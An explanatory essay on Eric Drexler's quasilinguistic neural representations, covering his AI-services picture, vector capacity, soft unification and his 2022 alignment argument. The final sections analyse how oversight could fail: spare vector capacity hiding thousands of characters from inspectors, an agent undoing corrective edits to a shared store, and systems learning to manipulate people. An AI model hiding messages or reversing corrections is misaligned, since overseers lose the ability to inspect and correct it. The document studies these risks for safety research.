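# Drexler's quasilinguistic neural representations: a proposed language for machine knowledge

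## The starting point, 2019 to 2021: where would AI services keep their knowledge?

Quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) are graphs of learned vectors, intended as a language in which AI systems would record what they know and share it with one another. K. Eric Drexler proposed them in 2021, when he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. He is an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology since the 1980s. His full account is a technical report, *QNRs* (2021), with 175 pages and 371 references. He also condensed the argument to two pages in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, a prospectus dated September 21, 2021.

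Drexler's 2021 proposal builds on a picture of advanced AI he published in 2019, in which many separate systems do the work that others expected of a single artificial mind. Each system would need a good deal of knowledge about the world. The 2019 work discusses at length how the systems would divide their work, but does not devote a chapter to where they would keep their knowledge.

### Embeddings, graphs and stores

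An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, an image, a product or an idea. A neural network learns these lists in training, and if the training goes well, similar things get similar lists. Each list also defines an arrow, or vector, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers (tens to thousands, usually). Researchers call this the latent space. The common measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

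$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with many dimensions, two random arrows are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size in $d$ dimensions, which is 0.08 when $d$ is 160. So a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to occur by chance, and a computer can use it as a sign that two items are related.

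Similarity search finds the stored items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Comparing the query with every item in turn takes a lot of computation. With a billion items of 160 numbers each, one query would take 160 billion multiplications. Faster methods existed well before QNRs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) cites an algorithm by Fu, Wang and Cai that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on one processor. The Chinese retailer Alibaba used the algorithm to recommend products across billions of items and customers.

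A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, like a railway map or the tree that shows how the words of a sentence depend on one another. Graphs are good at representing relationships, which embeddings handle clumsily. For example, averaging the embeddings of the words in "the dog bit the man" gives the same result as for "the man bit the dog", but a graph can distinguish the two sentences by using one link for the biter and another for the bitten.

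The last distinction is between knowledge held in a model's parameters and knowledge held in an external store. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. What such a model has learned about the boiling point of ethanol is spread over many parameters that are also used for other things, so nobody can simply look the fact up and correct it. The model can search an external store, read from it and add to it. People can fix or delete an entry, or note where it came from, without retraining anything.

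### General ability without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* grew out of documents that Drexler circulated between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to debates among people who worked on AI safety. Many of them pictured superintelligence as an agent, a single system with its own goals that could plan far ahead and rewrite itself to become smarter. Drexler instead started from what AI developers do, which is research and development that produces systems for tasks such as translation or image recognition. He calls performing such a task a service.

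Drexler then argues that people will automate AI research bit by bit, because advances in AI let them automate human tasks this way and AI research is made up of human tasks. AI will therefore speed up its own improvement, but the loop runs through many tools and development teams, and no system in it has to modify itself. Drexler (2019) named the end point of this process "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico. This collection of services is general because one of its services is making new services, so it can produce one for a task that none of the existing services can do.

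Drexler argued that a general agent would add little, not that it was impossible to build. Developers could use any technique that let an agent learn new skills equally well in a process that produces stable products for stated purposes, which engineers can test before release. He also argued that a group of systems with limited goals need not behave like one large system with a large goal, because the systems can compete and check each other's work. He listed many remaining dangers, including that good AI services would make dangerous agents easier to build.

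Drexler's favourite example was translation. The task is bounded, because it ends once the text is translated, but he accepted that a superb translator would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and geophysics. A narrow task can therefore call for broad knowledge. If services for translation, patent search and school tutoring all need to know chemistry, either each learns it separately or they all get it from a shared source.

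### What chapters 37 to 39 contain

Three late chapters of the 2019 report contain most of the ideas that Drexler later combined in his proposal. In chapter 37 he discusses the old division in AI between neural networks and symbolic methods. A neural network applies a fixed series of operations to vectors whose numbers mean nothing to a human reader. A symbolic program works on items with distinct meanings, arranged to match the structure of the problem. Drexler regards the two as complements. Neural networks had surpassed symbolic methods at perception and learning but still had trouble with logic and even counting, which are trivial for a symbolic program. In machine translation, too, neural systems had overtaken symbolic ones but often had trouble with sentence structure.

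He then goes through twenty-three ways researchers had already combined the two. Some networks wrote to and read from a memory outside their parameters, which let them represent more than the parameters alone allowed. Others, called message-passing networks, put an embedding at each node of a graph and sent further embeddings along the links. Researchers were using these to predict the properties of molecules, for example. These graphs of embeddings were already close to the data structure of a QNR, though nobody was yet using them as a language.

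Chapter 38 is about specialisation. Human organisations do things that no single person can by splitting up both the work and the knowledge. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different people can learn them at the same time. Drexler found a similar pattern inside neural networks. In a translation model by Shazeer and colleagues (2017), one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few out of thousands of small "expert" networks. The experts started out alike and came to specialise in different features of language during training, though no one had assigned them these specialities. This is decent evidence that division of labour helps, but weaker evidence for separate services, because Shazeer and colleagues trained all the experts together, inside one model.

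In chapter 39 Drexler asks how to find the right service for a task in a large collection. He proposes embedding tasks and services in the same space, with training that places each task near the services that perform it well. The embedding would encode the kind of task (vision, planning, language), the subject, the form of output and constraints such as speed or model size. Similarity search would then match tasks to services. Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor, with larger tiles for broader services. A task that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower service that uses more resources and develops a new service to fill the gap.

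The search in this scheme returns a system that can do something. In the 2021 prospectus, Drexler applies the same kind of search to a body of knowledge, where it returns content, and he again cites the Alibaba recommender as evidence that it works at scale.

### One system or many?

The main objection to the services picture is that a single integrated system would work better. Developers who train a system "end to end" give one network the whole job, from raw input to final output, and let training determine how the network divides the work. By 2019 this approach had beaten hand-designed pipelines in computer vision and language processing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but that a monolithic agent would then outperform them at most tasks.

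Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, went further into why. Many complex tasks do not split cleanly. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations and wide reading and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He also noted that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If AI services turn out to need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them, and the merged system would look a lot like the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. And if people insist on understanding what each module does and what passes between modules, they give up whatever better arrangement training would have found. Ngo saw a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one,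 while weak services are hard to combine into something competitive.

The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, which connects CAIS with work that Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller did in 1988 on "agoric" computing, in which software modules hold their own resources and provide services to one another. Hanson compares the critics with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalist firms to merge until a few giants ran everything. Economists have since studied when firms make things themselves and when they buy them from others. Firms do better to make something themselves when it needs tight coordination with their core decisions, or when a workable contract is hard to write. Otherwise smaller units tend to be more efficient, and most industries have not collapsed into one company. Hanson expects AI to be similar, and adds that even the best machine learning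 systems of the day had a lot of internal structure and would have more as their scope grew.

One weakness of the analogy is that Hanson's test depends on how much coordination a task needs, and Ngo claims that thinking needs a great deal of it throughout. So minds may be mostly the kind of thing a firm would make in-house. But Hanson does show that integration's successes in a few fields are a poor guide to how far it will go.

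The next few years supported the critics more than the simplest form of Drexler's picture. Large language models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions with one set of parameters. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, faults it for leaving out foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Drexler conceded much of this in his 2023 review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He still thought the abstract model held up, because developers went on to specialise these general models with further training and prompts, and to link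 them with other tools.

### What a shared store would change

Ngo's argument from shared faculties conflates two things that services might have in common. One is knowledge, such as the chemistry that both the translator and the tutor need, and the other is skill, such as reading, drawing inferences and noticing what matters. A common external store would deal with the first. Any number of services could search it for the chemistry they needed, each for its own bounded task, so they wouldn't have to be merged to give them all a broad view of the world. If services can also write to the store, an essay-writing service could at least record its changing understanding of a subject, the shifting impression Ngo describes, and a service researching the same subject could use that record.

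Whether the store could hold an overall impression without loss depends on the medium. People find overall impressions hard to put into words, so a store of plain text would keep only the part that someone managed to write down. The store also doesn't answer the second half of Ngo's point, because every service would still need enough skill to interpret what it looked up, and by the 2020s the systems with that skill were large general models.

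Drexler himself came to accept a version of this. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), he restated his picture of AI services, treating generality as one more specialised role. A broad model coordinates narrower ones and needs enough knowledge to form the right queries, while much of the detailed knowledge is in specialist models and external stores.

### The complaint of 2021

By the time Drexler wrote the QNR report, language models had become the most impressive systems in AI, and the report starts from what they lacked. He argues that human intellectual competence requires full literacy, meaning the ability to read, to reason about what one has read, and to write. Writing lets knowledge accumulate, because others can check what someone has worked out and build on it.

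The language models of 2021 did the first part of this very well. OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion words. Models like it could produce fluent text full of facts, but Drexler judged that their outputs "neither build nor communicate reliable knowledge". Readers could not tell the true statements from the plausible ones without checking them, so the text was not fit to add to a common body of knowledge. Whatever a model had learned stayed in its parameters.

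Machines could already process text on the scale of the internet, so Drexler did not see volume as the obstacle. He notes that Google's translation service was reading and writing more than 30 trillion words a year, a hundred times what GPT-3 had trained on. He wanted machines to write "things worth retaining" and to keep refining what they had written.

The complaint alone does not justify a new language. A model that wrote reliable English into a shared encyclopedia would resolve it, and errors written in vectors would still be errors. Drexler needed a separate argument to show that machines should not write in English or any other human language.

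## The 2021 proposal: a machine language made of vectors and graphs

Drexler proposed a machine language made of vectors joined into graphs. Human writing encodes the sounds of speech in a single line of symbols, and readers use word order and small grammatical words to work out how the words relate. Drexler saw no reason for machines to inherit this arrangement. He also doubted that a plain sequence of vectors, which is what a language model works on internally, was a good template for a machine language.

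A QNR is a graph that works somewhat like a sentence or a text, with a learned vector at each node and sometimes on the links. Training would shape the vectors and the links, so nobody would have to design a vocabulary or a grammar. Drexler sees "no sharp distinction" between QNRs and the vector and graph structures that researchers already had, and thinks QNRs were arguably in use by 2021.

### From a sentence to a graph

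Given the sentence "Maria sold the boat because it leaked" (not Drexler's example), a system would first give an embedding to each word that names a person, thing or event. The vector for "sold" would lie near the vectors for "auctioned" and "traded".

Links then take over the work of grammar. English shows that Maria is the seller by putting her name before the verb, while the graph has a link for the seller. "Because" turns into a link too:

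- selling → *seller* → Maria
- selling → *thing sold* → boat
- selling → *reason* → leaking
- leaking → *thing that leaks* → boat

The graph has no pronoun, because "it" and "the boat" are the same thing and share one node, with two links running into it. A syntax tree can't share a node this way, since each node in a tree has only one parent. The system has to work out what "it" refers to when writing the graph, so later readers don't have to. A reader who retrieves only the part about leaking still finds the boat, whereas the words "it leaked" on their own don't identify what leaked. Drexler expected rich embeddings and shared nodes to make the meaning of each part depend less on distant parts of the text.

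So far the graph contains roughly the same information as the English sentence. But the vector at the "boat" node doesn't have to match any English word. It could combine the boat's type, size and condition with information from a photograph. The "reason" link could have its own vector that distinguishes a main reason from an excuse. A system could also compress the whole graph into one vector and use that as a node in a larger graph. A reader's review of Drexler's full report, *QNR Prospects* (2022), describes composed concepts like these that correspond to phrases, sentences, books and things nobody has thought of yet.

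Drexler's examples have little to do with sentences. One is a grid of faces, each corresponding to a point in a space of face embeddings with very roughly 100 dimensions. People can see at a glance how neighbouring faces differ, but would find it hard to describe the differences in words. Drexler expects vectors to capture differences that are similarly hard to put into words in subjects where there is no picture to look at. His other example is a graph of the proteins in a yeast cell, with an embedding for each protein and links between those that interact. The graph describes part of the world and has a kind of syntax, but it is very different from anything a person would say.

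### "Strictly more expressive"

Drexler argues that QNRs "can be strictly more expressive than natural language". English combines words through syntax, while a QNR combines embeddings through a graph. A system can assign every English word its own vector and still have endless vectors left over. Every syntax tree can be written as a directed graph (one whose links have a direction), and many directed graphs are not trees. QNRs therefore include a counterpart to every English sentence, as well as many representations that no English sentence matches.

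This argument is sound, but it only establishes capacity. Paper is strictly more expressive than a typewriter in the same sense, since a person can copy any typed text onto it by hand and can also draw on it, but a given sheet may have nothing useful on it. A writer could also express a QNR in English by listing every number in its vectors and every link in its graph, though nobody could make sense of the result. The advantage of QNRs is that one node can directly hold what English could only spell out at impractical length.

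Drexler distinguishes the capacity of QNRs from their usefulness. He calls the idea that QNRs can strongly outperform human languages in practice "a stronger claim" and says it needs a much wider discussion.

One practical argument for vectors is that they suit the way neural networks learn. A network learns through a huge number of tiny adjustments, each in a direction that reduces its error, so the quantities it adjusts must be able to change by tiny amounts. A vector can move one percent of the way from "boat" to "ship", but no English word lies one percent of the way between them. In the abstract of *QNRs*, Drexler describes this problem as "nondifferentiable vocabularies" and gives it as one reason human language is a poor medium for neural learning. Links raise the same problem because a link is either there or not, but a system can give each possible link a strength between 0 and 1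 and adjust that instead.

### How many vectors fit

In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), Drexler estimated how many vectors an embedding space can hold if no two of them may have a cosine above 0.15, which keeps every pair at least 81 degrees apart. For a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size that Meta's Llama language models use, his estimate is more than $10^{20}$, far more than the number of synapses in a human brain.

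Random cosines follow a bell curve around zero, with the usual $1/\sqrt{d}$ as its standard deviation:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016$$

A cosine of 0.15 is therefore 9.6 standard deviations from the average, and the chance that two random vectors exceed it is about $4 \times 10^{-22}$. We can fill the space by adding random vectors one at a time and discarding any that come too close to an earlier one. Once $10^{20}$ vectors are in place, a new vector will be too close to $10^{20} \times 4 \times 10^{-22} = 0.04$ of them on average. About 96% of new vectors still fit, so the space is far from full.

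The result depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 roughly squares the count, to $10^{40}$. With 160 dimensions, as in the Alibaba recommender, once about two dozen vectors are in place, a new random vector is more likely than not to clash with at least one of them. A trained network can arrange its vectors better than chance, but a space with few dimensions still fills up.

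Drexler adds that in 4,096 dimensions even a cosine of 0.05 probably reflects something the network has learned, because it is more than three standard deviations from zero. This reasoning works for a single pair of vectors, but in a search through a billion unrelated vectors, nearly 700,000 would exceed 0.05 by chance. A large store would therefore need a much higher threshold.

Telling vectors apart is also easier than finding the right ones. Suppose ten documents have two-dimensional embeddings, spaced evenly around a circle. They form 45 possible pairs, but a search for the two documents closest to a query can return only the ten pairs of neighbours, never two documents from opposite sides. Extra dimensions allow more combinations, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that the dimension always limits how many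 different sets of top results searches can return. They then built LIMIT, a set of very simple queries designed to test this limit, and the best embedding models of the time failed it. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) varies the dimension in experiments and derives formulas that predict search performance from dimension and model size.

Both papers are about systems that give each document a single vector. A QNR store could give a document many vectors, one for each node, and search for several of them at once. So the limit doesn't count against QNRs, and may slightly favour them. But it makes $10^{20}$ a poor guide to how well a store would work.

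### Does the graph have to be explicit?

A single vector can hold more structure than it might seem to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a way to pack a sentence into one array of numbers, called a tensor product representation. It gives a vector $f$ to each thing and a vector $r$ to each role. For "the dog bit the man" it computes

$$v = f_{\text{dog}} \otimes r_{\text{biter}} + f_{\text{man}} \otimes r_{\text{bitten}}$$

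where $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second. To find out who did the biting, a program multiplies $v$ by $r_{\text{biter}}$. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the man's part comes to zero and the vector for the dog remains. "The man bit the dog" gives a different $v$, so this method avoids the problem with averaging.

Ordinary neural networks seem to learn something like this without being designed to. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that closely approximated the vectors of a variety of trained networks with explicit tensor products. This weakens one reason for QNRs, because a network that already represents who bit whom in its vectors doesn't need a graph to represent it.

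Drexler had partly allowed for this. He wrote in 2022 that where a program can compute connections from the embeddings, an explicit graph is only a way to improve performance. For a knowledge store, the improvement could still be large. Unlike a fixed-length vector, a graph can grow with its subject. Two documents that mention the same boat can link to one node, and someone who learns that the boat was really a barge can correct that node without changing anything else.

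### Combining two descriptions

Knowledge from different sources overlaps, so a store that only accumulated it would soon fill with near-duplicates and contradictions. Drexler proposes a remedy that borrows from logic programming and uses a lattice, a collection of descriptions ordered from specific to general in which any two have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. In Aït-Kaci and Pasi (2017), *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures*, unification finds the greatest lower bound, which is the most general description at least as specific as both, and generalization finds the least upper bound, which is the most specific description that covers both.

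Number ranges make these definitions concrete. Suppose one historian dates a shipwreck to between the years 30 and 50, and another to between 40 and 60. Unification gives the most general description that satisfies both, and generalization gives the most specific one that covers both:

$$[30,50] \wedge [40,60] = [40,50] \qquad\qquad [30,50] \vee [40,60] = [30,60]$$

The range 43 to 45 would also fit both historians' estimates, but it excludes years that neither ruled out. The range 0 to 100 would cover both estimates, but it is vaguer than necessary. If the second historian had said 60 to 80, no year would fit both estimates and unification would fail. The system could detect from this failure that its sources disagree.

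The same operations work on sentences with gaps. Unification fills in a partial record from another source. "Someone sold the boat to Tom" and "Maria sold the boat to someone" unify to "Maria sold the boat to Tom", provided they describe the same sale. Generalization extracts what several records have in common. From "Maria sold the boat to Tom" and "Maria sold the boat to Ann", it produces "Maria sold the boat to someone".

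Neither operation checks whether its inputs are true. If one of the historians had dated the wrong wreck, the range of 40 to 50 would be more precise than either estimate but quite possibly wrong. A store would also need to record where each claim came from and how far to trust it.

Exact unification fails too easily on ordinary knowledge. A record of Maria's boat and a record of Maria's yacht don't match because the symbols differ, even if both describe the same vessel. Aït-Kaci and Pasi extend the two operations to symbols that are only similar. Drexler likewise wants "approximate unification on soft semantic lattices", with embeddings supplying the similarity. Learned vectors won't automatically satisfy the laws of a lattice, so he suggests penalizing violations during training. The penalty might apply, for example, when combining a description with itself changes it.

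### What went wrong with soft unification

Soft unification lets two different symbols match, with a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how close their embeddings are. Suppose a program has the rule that a landslide sets off an alarm, but its database records only an earthquake. In ordinary logic, the rule wouldn't apply. With soft unification, the program can match "earthquake" to "landslide" with a score of, say, 0.5 and continue the proof.

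The best-known early system to learn such embeddings was the Neural Theorem Prover of 2017. It gave each proof the score of its weakest match, and each answer the score of its best proof. *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (Maene and De Raedt, 2023) showed that this scoring has several faults.

Programs with the same meaning can give different answers. Maene and De Raedt wrote two logically equivalent programs, each amounting to the statement that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equal to themselves. When queried whether $a$ equals $b$, the first program returns the similarity of $a$ and $b$, while the second can also match both of them to $c$. If $a$ and $b$ have a similarity of 0.2, but each has a similarity of 0.6 to $c$, the first program returns 0.2 and the second returns 0.6 (these numbers are illustrative).

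Detours can also raise a score. If landslide matches avalanche at 0.7 and avalanche matches earthquake at 0.7, the detour scores 0.7 under the weakest-match rule, higher than the direct match at 0.5. A designer could prevent this by requiring every direct match to score at least as high as the weaker of the two matches in any detour. But then the system could not represent gradual differences. If white matches grey at 0.5 and grey matches black at 0.5, white would have to match black at 0.5 or more.

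The scoring also slows learning, because each training step adjusts only the weakest match in the best proof. If a wrong proof starts with a high score, training keeps strengthening it and may never reach the right one.

Maene and De Raedt proposed a system called DeepSoftLog, which treats match scores as probabilities. For symbols $x$ and $y$ with embeddings $E(x)$ and $E(y)$, the score is

$$s(x,y) = e^{-d(E(x),\,E(y))}$$

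where $d$ is a distance. Scores along a chain of matches multiply, which means that the distances add up. No detour is shorter than the direct route, so a detour can't raise the score. White and black can now match at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Every proof contributes to the answer, so every proof can learn from it. For the distance they used the angle between embeddings, set up so that 90 degrees counts as completely different. In a space with many dimensions, this lets many symbols be unlike one another at once.

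They tested DeepSoftLog on a database of countries, where it had to infer, for instance, that France is in Europe from the facts that France borders Belgium and Belgium is in Europe. On the hardest version of the task, DeepSoftLog scored 97.9 out of 100, compared with 56.7 for the Neural Theorem Prover and 87.7 for a later version of that prover. On the middle version, restoring the old scoring rule cut DeepSoftLog's score from 97.7 to 23.7, which is good evidence that the faults matter in practice.

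Scale is a more serious problem for Drexler. A database of the world's countries is tiny next to the internet-scale stores he had in mind. Exact calculation in DeepSoftLog quickly becomes unmanageable as problems grow, and keeping only the few best proofs brings back the earlier problem with learning. If every symbol can match every other, the number of possible proofs explodes, so Maene and De Raedt let the programmer choose which symbols get embeddings. They note that simpler methods for embedding databases of facts can express less but scale far better. An internet-scale store would probably have to use similarity search to pick a few candidates and apply unification only to those.

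### Learning the language and filling the store

Drexler presented QNRs as a direction for research. His two-page prospectus describes no trained QNR system and gives no test results, and its claims about benefits use words like "could" and "prospective". It also outlines how researchers might start, using methods they already knew.

In the main training proposal, one network converts a passage into a QNR graph, and a second network produces text from that graph alone, either the original passage or a translation. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce errors in the output. Since the graph is the only channel between the networks, it has to contain the information needed for the output. Translation is particularly useful because English wording is less helpful in a graph that has to support translation into both French and Japanese.

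The first network could still encode the whole passage in one very large vector and leave the graph unused. Drexler's prospectus calls for network designs with a built-in bias toward language-like structure, but does not specify how strong that bias would have to be.

His other proposal adapts the fill-in-the-gap exercises that trained earlier language models such as Google's BERT. Instead of guessing missing words, as BERT did, a QNR model would guess missing pieces of meaning. If the "leaking" node in the graph about Maria's boat were hidden, the model would have to predict a vector for the reason she sold it. "Needed repairs" would be nearly right because its vector would be close to the hidden one, even though the wording is different. Drexler hoped that such exercises would teach models to reason about abstract ideas. A known risk is that a model can get a perfect score by making all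 its vectors identical. Training it to produce text at the same time would discourage this, because identical vectors are no help in writing the passage back out.

Once trained, the system would translate large amounts of existing text into QNRs. It would compare new graphs with stored ones, merge those that agree, and store the improved version. Drexler imagined applications including question answering, content moderation, mathematics and medicine.

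Drexler suggests keeping a fixed table of vectors and storing only their index numbers, which could make the store compact. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of the 300 billion words that GPT-3 trained on would take some 2.5 petabytes. With a table of about a million vectors, the indexes would take roughly 750 gigabytes and the table under 9 gigabytes, not counting the links. But a fixed table would again mean a finite vocabulary, though one much larger than that of English, and rounding each vector to the nearest entry would lose some of the fine distinctions that made vectors attractive.

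Keeping the vectors compatible looks harder than storing them. *QNR Prospects* considers having Wikipedia add a QNR to each of its widely used pages, so that volunteers could build the store together. Its author hoped each page could have a stable, standard representation, but found that adding concepts bit by bit seemed to give worse results. He concluded that the work would need more central management than Wikipedia usually has. Two networks trained separately can give the same concept quite different vectors, so contributors would have to share an encoder or translate between encoders. Replacing the encoder with a better one would also mean converting the old entries or rebuilding them from their sources.

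## The 2022 safety argument and the objections to it

In February 2022, Drexler extended his proposal to AI safety in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*. He posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

Drexler argues that if future AI systems will probably keep much of their knowledge in QNRs, alignment researchers should work out what such systems would be like, including the dangers. Even if QNRs are only feasible, he argues, researchers should study them as a possible solution, and developers might choose to build them early, ahead of riskier designs.

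The first condition is easy to meet, because Drexler's definition is loose enough that almost any store of linked embeddings would count. But the definition doesn't specify details that matter for safety, such as whether each part of a graph has a meaning of its own. Drexler also compares QNR stores with human memory. People can learn a fact from one reading, connect it with others and recall it by association, and a QNR store would do much the same by writing an entry, linking nodes and running a similarity search. This comparison is a fair reason to expect machine memories with these features, but not to expect them to be easy to inspect, since human memories aren't.

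The case for building QNRs early therefore depends on the four benefits that Drexler claims for them.

### Reading the store

The first benefit is interpretability, or how well people can understand what a model's internal representations mean. Drexler expects a QNR store to be easier to interpret than a system that people can understand only through its inputs and outputs, because the QNR format should push training toward separate units of meaning that combine in distinct ways. Developers could strengthen this tendency during training. In the graph about Maria's boat, an inspector could look at the boat, the leak and the link between them one at a time.

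How much an inspector would understand depends on the content. Some QNRs might track human language closely, perhaps because the system learned by translating text, and a program could turn them into English with some loss. Others might not fit into words, but people could grasp them in outline from a diagram or a demonstration. In the worst case that Drexler considers plausible, people could recognise only that a graph was about "stars, not molecules; humans, not trees".

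That worst case would not help much with safety. Someone checking a system that manages hospital staff already expects its graphs to be about people, and needs to know whether a particular graph is a plan to help them or to mislead them. Even in the best case, translation could lose the detail that matters. For example, if the vector on a "reason" link distinguishes a main reason from an excuse, translating the link as just "because" removes the distinction.

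In a later forum comment, Drexler placed less importance on people being able to read the messages machines send one another. He still saw strong advantages in replacing words with embeddings, and he expected capable systems to be able to explain such messages to people, but he thought it "unwise to rely on" this. By then he favoured what he called open agency, in which some models draft proposals and others evaluate them before anyone acts. He would let the drafting models exchange messages that nobody could read. The resulting plan must specify concrete actions, so it is readable at a basic level, and evaluators can favour plans whose explanations stand up to scrutiny.

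This position is more modest than the one in the 2022 post, and I think it is safer to build on, but a readable plan can still have a hidden purpose. For example, an order for laboratory chemicals can be clear as a list of actions without showing what the chemicals are for.

### Where unreadable knowledge could go

The most substantial objection to the post came from a commenter who described the objection as "something like 'conservation of computation'". The commenter expected that a learning system without constraints would not store what it learned in simple graphs. Its representations would be only loosely hierarchical, with complicated connections that also changed the system's state as it used them. If developers forced the system to use simple graphs of pieces that people understand, and it performed as well as before, the commenter would infer that the complicated processing was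 still happening in the unconstrained parts of the system. The commenter expected training to keep pushing useful but unreadable knowledge into those parts, and thought this would be harder to prevent with stronger training processes. The commenter still thought QNRs could be a useful rough model of what an AI knows.

Drexler replied that he didn't understand the phrase "conservation of computation", and that the objection assumed a single agent with one learning process. He expected many systems to learn different tasks in parallel, as in his 2019 picture of AI services. Learning to drive does not teach a system to run a factory or understand quantum physics. Each system would have enough resources for its own task but not "orders of magnitude more than necessary", and would send difficult problems to services in the cloud. A driving system could use an opaque network for steering but would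 look up most other things in the shared store.

The reply works for the driving system, which would have little spare capacity for unreadable knowledge about physics or its owners. It works less well for the cloud services, which would need a lot of capacity to handle the difficult problems. They would therefore have the most room for unreadable knowledge and could do the most harm with it. As general models took over more of the work that Drexler had assigned to specialised services, the assumption that systems would be tightly limited became harder to defend.

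There is also room inside the store itself. By Drexler's later estimate, a space of 4,096 dimensions holds more than $10^{20}$ clearly distinct vectors, so the choice of one vector can convey at least

$$\log_2 10^{20} \approx 66 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of a million ordinary concepts takes 20 bits, which leaves 46 bits per node. Across a graph of 1,000 nodes, those remaining bits could hold more than 5,000 characters of text, and an inspector who read only the nearest English label for each node would miss all of it. In another comment, Drexler suggested that communication between components tends to expose information, and that developers might make it more interpretable by controlling what background the components share. He left open how to train systems against steganography, the hiding of one message inside another.

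The commenter's premise may also be wrong. The 2026 work on tensor products suggests that networks tend to learn explicit symbolic structures anyway. If so, a graph format would constrain them less than the commenter feared, and training would be less likely to produce networks that bypass it.

### Values from human writing

The second benefit Drexler claims is that AI systems could learn what people want by reading and combining large amounts of human writing. Many alignment researchers had expected AI systems to have trouble learning this. He lists history, news, fiction, legal codes, court records and philosophy among the sources. The result would include a model of law and ethical principles, as well as predictions of what people care about. It could record that people disagree, contradict themselves and have no settled preference between some outcomes, without having to force their preferences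 into one consistent ranking.

Drexler proposes training a model to read a description of an action or situation and predict how people would describe their reactions to it. For example, if a hospital gave its last bed to the younger of two patients, the model would have to predict both the approval and the outrage. The internet is full of such data because, as he notes, people enjoy expressing their opinions. He expects this training to favour "ontological alignment", meaning that the model divides the world into roughly the same things and categories as people do.

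Drexler also sees a safety advantage in learning from a fixed collection of text. A system that learns by interacting with people could learn to manipulate them for better feedback, but a model trained only on fixed text has nobody to manipulate during training. Its developers could keep the finished model static and treat it as provisional. People could test it by inventing hypothetical cases to provoke bad answers, as Google's testers had done with its chatbot LaMDA.

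Drexler acknowledges the gap between what people say and what they mean, think, or would think after better-informed reflection. He calls the questions this raises deep but familiar, and does not try to settle them. A different problem for his argument is that the training works just as well without QNRs. Any language model that learns from ordinary text learns something about how people react to things. QNRs could add a place to keep this knowledge outside the model's parameters, where people could examine and revise it.

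Peter McCluskey, who wrote the July 2022 review *QNR Prospects*, changed his mind partly because of this. He had assumed that a general AI early in its learning would have too crude a picture of the world to represent a goal like "do what humans want". Its developers would have to give it another goal first and replace it at the right moment, which seemed very hard to identify. If a rich store of knowledge already existed, a new system could start with a goal that refers to concepts in the store. McCluskey then asked what would happen once the system could alter the store's description of its goal. He wrote that he had gone from assuming this kind of alignment was hopeless to "feeling confused".

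### Editing a shared store

McCluskey's question bears directly on the third benefit, corrigibility. A corrigible system lets people correct it, even when resisting would help it achieve its current goals. Drexler argues that if concepts and rules have more or less separate representations in a store, people can find and change them, somewhat as they would edit a list of statements. Many agents would use the same store, so one edit could reach all of them without anyone changing each agent's past experience or the rewards used to train it. The knowledge in the store could come from science, history and experiments in closed test environments. Drexler considers this safer than having each agent learn by trial and error in the real world.

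An editable store gives people a way to make corrections, but corrigibility also requires that an agent not resist them. An agent that can write to the store, as Drexler wants, could undo an edit that got in its way. Access controls would help, as would a record of who changed what, which the store would need anyway to deal with ordinary mistakes. Bad edits would also spread through a shared store as efficiently as good ones.

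A more specific problem comes from Drexler's own footnotes to the 2022 post. He notes that a system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because a neural model can "distill" the content for common operations. Developers distill the content by training a model on material from the store until the model can reproduce it from its parameters. Drexler cites work that did this with a graph of commonsense knowledge.

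Suppose an entry in the store wrongly lists a drug as safe during pregnancy, and a medical assistant has distilled that entry. When a pharmacist corrects it, any system that looks the drug up gets the right answer, but the assistant's parameters haven't changed, so it keeps recommending the drug until its developers retrain it. If they retrain it every 90 days, a correction will take 45 days on average to reach it. The assistant may also have learned other things that depended on the error, such as which drugs to suggest as alternatives, and further training on the corrected entry won't necessarily remove them.

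Distillation makes most sense for knowledge that a system uses all the time, because it saves the most lookups there. So the knowledge that most influences a system's behaviour is also the most likely to be held in the model, where an edit to the external store can't change it. A model can also have its own version of an entry without deliberate distillation. Drexler notes that models and external stores can contain overlapping knowledge, and he sees this as a way to integrate the two more deeply. But this overlap is a drawback for corrigibility, because a model that learned about the drug from ordinary text might still act on what it learned there after reading the corrected entry.

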